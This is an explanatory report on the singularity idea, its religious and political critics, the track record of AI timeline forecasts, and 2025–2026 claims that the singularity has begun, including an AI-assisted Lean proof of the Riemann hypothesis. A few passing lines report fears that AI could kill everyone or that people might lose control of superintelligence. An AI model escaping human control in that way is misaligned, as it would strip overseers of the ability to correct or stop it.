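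Teilhard and Fedorov influenced some people who hoped to defeat death or unite minds, but there seems to be no comparable evidence that they influenced the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good came to that idea by thinking about computers, and Teilhard's account of converging minds doesn't include a machine that designs a better machine.

### What fieldwork shows about believers

Anthropologists who have spent time with believers disagree about whether "religion" is the right word. Abou Farman, who studied American cryonicists and transhumanists for *On Not Dying* (2020), treats their search for immortality as a product of secular thought rather than religion in disguise. People who think a person is made only of matter can't look forward to heaven, but they can hope that someone will repair or copy that matter.

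Some believers are openly religious. For *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), Jon Bialecki did fieldwork with the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members think God may keep the promise of resurrection through human technology. This idea is easier for Mormons to accept than for most Christians, because the Mormon church already teaches that people can become like God.

There has also been at least one church of AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, set up Way of the Future in 2015 to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. It attracted few followers and closed a few years later, though he has since talked of reviving it.

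Geraci's 2010 book draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. These interviews can't support the claim in the publisher's description that Apocalyptic AI is "the ideology of choice for online gamers". Interviews are a good way to learn how people think and what they get from the idea, but they are poor evidence of how many people share it, especially when the people interviewed already spend much of their time in a virtual world.

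We also can't learn from fieldwork what machines will do. Fear of death may explain why someone finds uploading attractive, but it doesn't affect how many connections a human brain has. Geraci separates the two questions, writing that the promises matter for public debate whether or not they are plausible. He does give an opinion about the machines in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he answers "Probably not" to the question of whether better e-mail software would herald an age of immortal robots.

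### Does a religious origin count against the idea?

The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, calls the singularity movement "a kind of secular religion" and "science fiction as social movement". Even if he is right, the movement's forecast could still be correct. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 physicists announced that they had detected radiation left over from the early universe, which was evidence for the theory regardless of Lemaître's faith.

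The origin of a belief matters more when the main evidence for it is that many clever people hold it. If people believe in the singularity partly because they want to live forever, the number of believers is weak evidence that it will happen. The comparison with religion is therefore a good reason to discount enthusiasm, even from experts. It does not affect arguments that anyone can check, such as the calculation of whether AI research speeds itself up faster than the remaining problems get harder.

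### Are people only passengers?

Jaron Lanier has a different complaint, which would matter even if every forecast came true. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacks a set of beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism". He lists six:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is an illusion or doesn't matter.
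4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will make computers better in kind as well as quicker.
6. Computers will soon take control of life and matter, perhaps in about 2020.

He calls the last belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and compares its sense of historical destiny with that of Marxism.

Lanier thinks belief in clever machines makes people behave stupidly. Turing had proposed that a computer counts as intelligent if a judge can't tell it from a person. Lanier points out that the computer can also pass if the judge becomes less intelligent. He gives the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need so that a simple program will give them a better credit rating. The program then looks wise because they have adapted to it. This is a useful warning about any claim that machines have overtaken us, since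 people may have become less intelligent.

Part of his case is weaker now. He argued that software was hardly improving, citing his new laptop, which took all night to index its files when a much slower one had needed an hour ten years earlier. He also wrote that people had given no evidence that they could write software able to start designing its own successors. AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, although people still direct the work.

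Lanier's main point doesn't depend on software. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote. Kurzweil presents progress as a law, and Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Lanier answers that whatever happens will result from what particular people do.

Vinge's argument about competition is a partial reply, since telling developers to be responsible won't stop a race between them. But people can sometimes agree not to race. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being since, although a technique exists and the first to do it would be famous. Human cloning is much easier to forgo than AI because it offers little money or military power, but it still shows that something possible isn't necessarily inevitable.

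Kurzweil replied at length to Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he agrees that subjective experience is real and important. The singularity's most famous advocate therefore does not hold every belief on Lanier's list of cybernetic totalist beliefs. Lanier had admitted that his opponents did not all think alike, and their differences were a bigger problem for the next critics who grouped them under one name.

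### The charge of eugenics

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on thinking more clearly. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermists, who once included Torres, hold that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

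Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of one another, share members and funders, and together drive the race to build AGI. They trace the movements to eugenics through transhumanism. As *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their account, the first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, while the second wave, from the 1990s, hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Gebru and Torres think the second wave kept the first's contempt for supposedly inferior people, and they see it in the movements' preoccupation with IQ.

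The historical link to eugenics is real. Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Good proposed breeding human geniuses if machines reached a limit. There is also evidence of racism in the later movement. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist e-mail he had sent to the extropians' list in the 1990s.

Gebru and Torres worked from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and earlier histories. These sources can show who said what and who paid whom, but it would take a survey to find out how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people who work on AI. Transhumanists also object that they want people to choose their own enhancements, whereas American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them by force. In a conversation published in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres replies that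 a programme of voluntary enhancement would in practice end up restricting freedom. That is possible, for instance if employers came to expect enhanced workers, but the claim would need a separate argument.

The weakest claim is that eugenics drives the race to AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. A company can want a machine that does every job simply because it could sell one.

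Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label groups together people who disagree about nearly everything important. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Brennan nevertheless concedes part of the case, noting that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a lot, such as choosing leaders by vote. Torres makes a similar point in the Truthdig conversation, saying that the two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill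 us. The grouping is therefore useful for describing shared assumptions, but not for predicting what any one member believes or wants done.

Torres has also called the bundle "a new, secular religion" in which people build heaven themselves. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves and traces their way of talking about millenarian movements to Christian theology of the early twentieth century. A religious ancestry can't refute either Gebru and Torres or the people they criticise.

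A more serious worry is that almost any sacrifice now could seem justified if trillions of future lives depend on AI going well. Brennan replies that the large funders divide their money between present and future people, and that those who work on AI risk expect the danger within decades and are not gambling on a minuscule chance. This is reassuring about how most of them behave, but it doesn't refute the reasoning. Brennan admits that people who hold these views find it hard to name a principle for stopping short of its extreme conclusions.

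One argument by Gebru and Torres holds regardless of the field's historical links to eugenics and the singularity. Engineers normally test a product against what it is supposed to do, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no defined set of functions to test. Developers can test it on thousands of tasks and still miss the one that causes harm.

### Who profits from the story?

Adam Becker makes the broadest political case in *More Everything Forever*, describing an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, promises escape from all limits, including death, and is very profitable for the people who preach it. Voters and governments that expect a superintelligent machine to solve climate change soon, for instance, have less reason to deal with it now. He concludes that the underlying problem is the wealth and power of a few technology billionaires,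 and he wants to tax that wealth away.

The commercial argument is that a company building Good's last invention can promise investors a share of nearly everything, while one selling accounting software can promise only a share of that market. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the institute that Gebru founded, mocks Altman for putting the price of this future at seven trillion dollars. Even warnings that the product might end the world can help, since they imply that it is powerful. Gebru and Torres also argue that companies talk about future extinction to avoid answering for harm they do today.

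Critics also suspect that money affects what researchers can publish. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who say mainstream computer science is constrained by the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". The constraint can't be complete, because researchers criticise the industry's goals in print, for example in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

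Financial interest can't explain where the idea came from, because Good and Vinge had no AI company to finance. It also can't explain why some people hold the idea today. MIRI wants the whole industry to stop. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. A year later Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back the shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused.

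These cases are good evidence that the story isn't only a sales pitch, but they don't show that the executives still selling it are sincere. A person who gives up a fortune is probably sincere, though he may be wrong, but an executive who announces the singularity while raising money might do so whether or not he believed in it. Commercial interest also affects which believers the public hears from, because a company with billions of dollars can spread its version far more widely than a small institute.

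## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasts of computing power have done fairly well, but forecasts of when machines would match or surpass people have either failed or not yet come due. The best-known dates, 2029, 2030 and 2045, are still in the future. Kurzweil counts 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct, but outside readers judged fewer than half correct. Surveys of AI researchers give median dates from 2040 to 2116, depending largely on how the question was worded. In recent years, however, panels of forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests.

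### The dates so far

| Made in | Forecaster | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine is more probable than not within the twentieth century | Failed |
| 1988 | Moravec | Supercomputers will have the computing power of a human brain by 2010 | Came true, on his estimate of the brain |
| 1988 | Moravec | A $1,000 computer will have it by 2030 | Came true by 2022, on the same estimate |
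| 1993 | Vinge | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years | Failed, on the natural reading |
| 1993 | Vinge | He will be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrives before 2005 | Correct |
| 1993 | Vinge | He will be surprised if it arrives after 2030 | Open |
| 1998 | Moravec | Human-level AI by 2040, and far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| 2005, repeated in 2024 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
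| 2005, repeated in 2024 | Kurzweil | The singularity by 2045 | Open |

Good's failed forecast is only weak evidence that he judged the odds badly. "More probable than not" may mean a 55% chance, and events with a 55% chance fail to happen almost half the time. We would need many such forecasts to judge how accurate his probabilities were. Von Foerster's date of November 2026 failed more clearly, because world population stopped following his curve decades ago.

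Moravec made separate forecasts for hardware and for intelligence. His 2010 date was for the hardware, though people sometimes say he predicted human-level AI for that year. In November 2010 the fastest supercomputer did about 2.5 quadrillion calculations per second, 250 times his estimate for the brain. A year later another supercomputer passed Kurzweil's higher estimate of 10 quadrillion, but nobody had human-level AI in either year.

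In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate of the brain's computing power and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. He was less consistent about intelligence, giving 2040 for human-level AI in a book from the same period but writing in the article *Rise of the Robots* that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

AI researchers were already arguing in the 1970s about whether computers were fast enough for human-level AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought they were and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. McCarthy joked that this would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the computers were far too slow, since they couldn't even handle simple vision in real time. He was right about that, but by 2010 it was clear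 that faster computers alone were not enough to produce human-level AI.

Vinge's 1993 paper gives two deadlines. Its abstract gives thirty years for the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence", a period that ended in 2023. If the chips of 2023 count as those means, and people just hadn't learned how to use them, it's hard to see what would have counted as a failure. In the main text, Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He therefore named specific years, so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline.

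### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Nobody can score Kurzweil's main forecasts yet, but he also made many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed 147 of those for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a year or two, which together make 86%. He called 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He repeated the 86% figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he gave self-driving cars as an example of a miss.

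Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked other people to check. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, scored almost all the same statements. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages:

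| Judge | Predictions for | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Second group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The difference for 2009 comes mostly from disagreement about what Kurzweil's words meant, and very little of it from timing. Armstrong gave him two extra years, until 2011, and Kurzweil's own score is still 78% if we don't count the predictions he called "essentially correct" as correct.

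Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as correct, citing music players worn on the sleeve, health monitors woven into underwear and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie accepted phones and music players as computers but still found the description a little off. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined a computer built into a coat or an earring rather than a phone carried in a pocket.

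Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips. He defended this by pointing to image sensors and a few other products, though he also cited a forecast that one of the main types would have only 6% of the chip market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum called such chips a niche product. Kurzweil was right if "commonly used" means that the chips are on sale and some people use them, but not if it means that they are normal.

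Armstrong told his volunteers to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction, and to give no benefit of the doubt to vague wording. That seems the right test for a forecaster who says he studies trends to time his inventions. For example, a company that built factories in 1999 to meet mass demand for three-dimensional chips in 2009 would have lost money.

The scores also depend on how people divide the book into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 in October, while Armstrong counted 172 statements. One passage says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel but local roads are still mostly conventional. This is a miss if it counts as one prediction, but a miss and a hit if it counts as two.

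None of these percentages measures skill directly, because a forecaster can raise his score by predicting the obvious. Armstrong gave full marks for statements as safe as "computers will get faster". Rennie makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's much-praised 1990 forecast that people would use computer networks for everyday tasks. The French already had almost three million terminals for this in 1987. But many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were specific enough that getting 30 to 42% of them right is respectable. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's self-assessment very inaccurate, which seems fair.

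The 2019 predictions did much worse. All the volunteers who judged them agreed that five were completely false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including a prediction that artificial touch would be convincing and that people would often prefer it to ordinary contact. The second most accurate prediction was that people would have nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy.

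Some of Kurzweil's readers think he is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. In 1999 he had already predicted human-level AI for 2029. That date becomes 2039 if everything arrives ten years late, or 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects, since thirty years become sixty. Neither correction is very convincing for AI, because he seems to have done better on software than on hardware and biology. His predictions about speech recognition and machine translation largely came true by 2019.

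In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so Kurzweil hasn't won yet. He has said that if a machine doesn't pass until 2033, he will lose the money but his view of the future will have been "essentially correct".

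### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had collected. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions the researchers attributed to experts, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to other people. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The researchers concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

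That conclusion rested on a mistake with a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Grace reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree about the error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

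| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts clearly differ. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they understand it, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it soon, so the difference doesn't show which group knows most.

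The tendency to predict "about twenty years" remains after the correction, at least among AGI researchers and futurists. This tendency is a good reason to give such predictions little weight, but it doesn't make them false. A 1965 prediction for 1985 failed, but a 2010 prediction for 2030 used the same interval and could still prove correct.

A popular explanation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against the law, but people may still prefer dates they will probably live to see. For most people in mid-career, that includes a date twenty years ahead.

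They also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts, whatever the forecaster's motives. Experts do best when they often make similar judgements and quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for feedback and gets it only once.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys average out individual quirks, but the results depend on who answers and on what has to happen. Here are the main ones, with the year by which the typical respondent or the combined forecast gives a 50% chance:

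| Survey or platform | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Machine-learning authors, 2016 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | about 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
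| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a simple Turing test and a school maths exam, resolves ambiguous sentences and quickly learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answers exam questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI outdoes a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
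| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people at conferences on AGI and the most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies to 549 invitations. People who attend AGI conferences are more likely than most researchers to think that AGI is close. The most-cited authors gave 2050 as their estimate for human-level AI, ten years later than the whole sample. The typical respondent gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, but only 10% within two years.

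Katja Grace and her colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2016 by writing to everyone who had published at two large machine-learning conferences the year before. About a fifth replied. They also asked some respondents how likely it was that an argument for the intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% said this was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% said the chances were about even, and 50% said it was unlikely or quite unlikely. This is the clearest early evidence of what ordinary AI researchers thought of the idea, but they answered six years before ChatGPT was released.

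In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast for when machines could do every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But the survey also revealed a problem with all such dates, because the answer depended on how the question was worded. Some respondents, chosen at random, were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast was 69 years later. It should not have been later at all, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The difference between the two wordings was larger than the 13-year change between surveys, which followed a year of very rapid progress in AI.

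Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines its questions much more precisely. Each date combines the forecasts of about 1,800 or 1,900 people, many of them presumably enthusiasts. But a system could fail one of the required tests, such as assembling a model car, and still transform the economy, or it could pass them all and be unable to run a business.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the latest figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The experts therefore give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%.

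The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts on the trend in how long a task AI systems can complete. METR measures the length of task that a system completes in half its attempts, counted as the time a skilled person would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, puts the doubling time of this length at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would go from two-day tasks to month-long tasks in a little over a year. The trend doesn't show how long a task AI must handle before it can replace a programmer, and forecasts based on it can change a lot. In late 2025, the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had.

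### Too early and too late

Adding a few decades to the forecasts would have worked badly for the tests that researchers use to measure AI progress. A reader who knew only about Good and the failed predictions in the database would probably make that correction to any date for AI.

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to score about 13% by June 2022, and it scored 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the experts said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to write passable high-school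 essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them in 2022.

Several surprises of this kind in the same direction suggest a bias, though a single one proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The institute now says that recent results on such tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The early dates and the late ones probably failed for different reasons. Moravec could chart the growth of computing power, but not the discovery of methods that would turn it into intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from work and money, and point out that people are fairly good at predicting grind. Nobody in 1988 could say when the missing insights would come, because they didn't know which ones were missing.

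After 2020, much more of the progress came from scaling up methods that improved reliably with more computing power and data. Companies increased their spending enormously. Forecasters who extended the slower progress of earlier years missed this. Mathematics also suited the new methods unusually well because its answers can be checked.

The panels underestimated AI's progress on the tests, but we can't simply move their AGI dates earlier by the same amount. A test is a narrow target that companies can aim at, whereas the institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those where nobody can quickly check the work. An expert's forecast could be five years too late for the Mathematical Olympiad and still too early for AI that can run a law firm.

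## What do people mean when they say the singularity has begun?

Most technology leaders who say the singularity has begun mean that AI is speeding up software, science or business. This is the accelerating-change meaning, although some of them talk about event horizons. None of them has offered good evidence of an intelligence explosion, which is the stricter meaning used by many of the researchers who disagree with them. The best evidence of a break with the past comes from mathematics, where in November 2026 computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI model had helped to find and that no human yet fully understands.

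### From "near the singularity" to "welcome"

On 4 January 2025, Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side" (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, 2025). He was more certain by 10 June, when he opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026). Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, picked a starting date. In an onstage interview, transcribed in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison mentions that they had opened the previous day by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity". Counting from 1 January, day 119 was 29 April.

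In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam writes in *AI singularity explained* that he said this after Google's developer conference on 20 May, while Kahn places the remark on a Stanford University podcast, so he may have used the phrase twice. He was the most cautious of the group, since his phrase implies that the singularity is still ahead, and he described the present progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

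On 22 July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. In a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity", adding that he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) opens by saying he claimed that AI can now improve itself, but none of its quotes from him mention self-improvement.

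The Collisons repeated their claim in an August letter to investors. Stripe (2026) called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" but went on: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Kahn misquotes this as an announcement that the world "had entered the singularity". The original wording is more modest, because the founders were explaining an assumption they had chosen to run their company on. They also used it to argue for keeping Stripe private, which Payments Dive reports they saw as a growing advantage in such a period.

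Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case on 17 October, in a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told them (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Kahn concluded in *Fortune* on 21 November that whether we are in the singularity "may be a matter of interpretation".

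Musk returned to the subject the next day, after the news about the Riemann hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he declared superintelligence had arrived and wrote "Welcome to the Singularity", without naming a model. That day Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, described the arrival as still in progress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warning that people might lose control of it.

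The speakers differ in what they mean and in how much evidence they give:

| Speaker | Meaning | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Accelerating change, in the language of the event horizon | Scientists who say AI has made them two or three times as productive |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Unclear, but something still ahead | The progress of AI agents |
| Musk, July 2026 | Not stated | The recent advances in the post he answered |
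| Altman, July 2026 | Not stated | Mainly that an old lunchtime fantasy now seems real |
| The Collisons, August 2026 | Accelerating change | A sharp rise in new firms |
| Clark, October 2026 | Accelerating change in science | Results in mathematics, biology, robotics and programming |
| Musk, November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | The Riemann proof |

### Altman's curve and Good's explosion

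Altman's essay describes three feedback loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and one day robots might build more robots. But Altman calls the first loop only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and admits that it differs from an AI system rewriting its own code without help. He expects the change to feel "impressive but manageable", because he sees progress as "one smooth curve".

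Good expected ultraintelligent machines to leave human intelligence far behind, so their ideas would be better than people's. Altman expects human ideas to still matter in the 2030s, when he thinks the world will be "limited by good ideas" and people who have them will finally get their chance.

Growth can be smooth in both pictures, since the hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date is smooth until that date. The pictures differ in whether each doubling takes less time than the last. If it does, people who coped well with the past five years can't assume they will cope with the next five.

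Altman also says that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the same observation to argue against him. If people seem to be at a critical point wherever they are on the curve, that impression is no evidence that they have reached one.

Some of the essay's forecasts are specific enough to check. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and in mathematics it did. He expected robots that can do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. He also wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Someone who took Vinge's event horizon literally could not claim to know that. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that the essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be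 fine when the default is the opposite. Altman puts making AI reliably follow human wishes first on his list of tasks, but he gives no reason to think that a smooth curve leaves enough time for it.

### Clark's Vinge and the real one

Clark at least defined the singularity, as a time when AI makes science and technology move so fast that people struggle to keep up. For support, he quoted Vinge: "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid."

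Vinge didn't count faster progress as a singularity unless the condition at the start of his sentence was met. Clark claimed that 2026 had brought the "first signs" that AI systems "may be capable" of working at the frontier of science, which is much weaker than "The singularity is here". He didn't say that the intelligence in Vinge's condition exists, so by Vinge's definition what he described is at most a sign that the singularity is coming.

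Clark could reasonably defend himself with Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification, though he didn't make that argument. A mathematician who uses AI to prove what nobody could prove alone might qualify as superhumanly intelligent, at least in mathematics.

His other examples were AI-designed viruses and drugs, AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, and Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He was most impressed that much the same underlying technology did all of this. He also predicted that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, which he noted would reverse the long fall in research productivity.

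### What the mathematics shows

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Kahn, they address more than 370 open problems, about two manuscripts per problem, so the total of 722 overstates the achievement. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

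Mathematicians told Kahn's magazine that working through the proofs could take months or years. Lean can show that a result is correct, but people still have to judge whether it is important. TechCentral (2026) reports that more than 3,300 researchers have signed the Leiden declaration, which warns against announcing such results in press releases and blog posts instead of submitting them to peer review.

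The Riemann proof has been checked much more thoroughly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

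1. The library's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had vetted it.
2. The code runs through without errors. Dozens of people reported this independently.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two separate programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The last check matters because Lean has had bugs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis but not the more general one that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

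Alpöge steered the work. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a step that fails for whole numbers. Claude then made the crucial advances and near the end "far outpaced me", he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic says Claude had earlier failed to resolve the hypothesis and produced a smaller result by accident.

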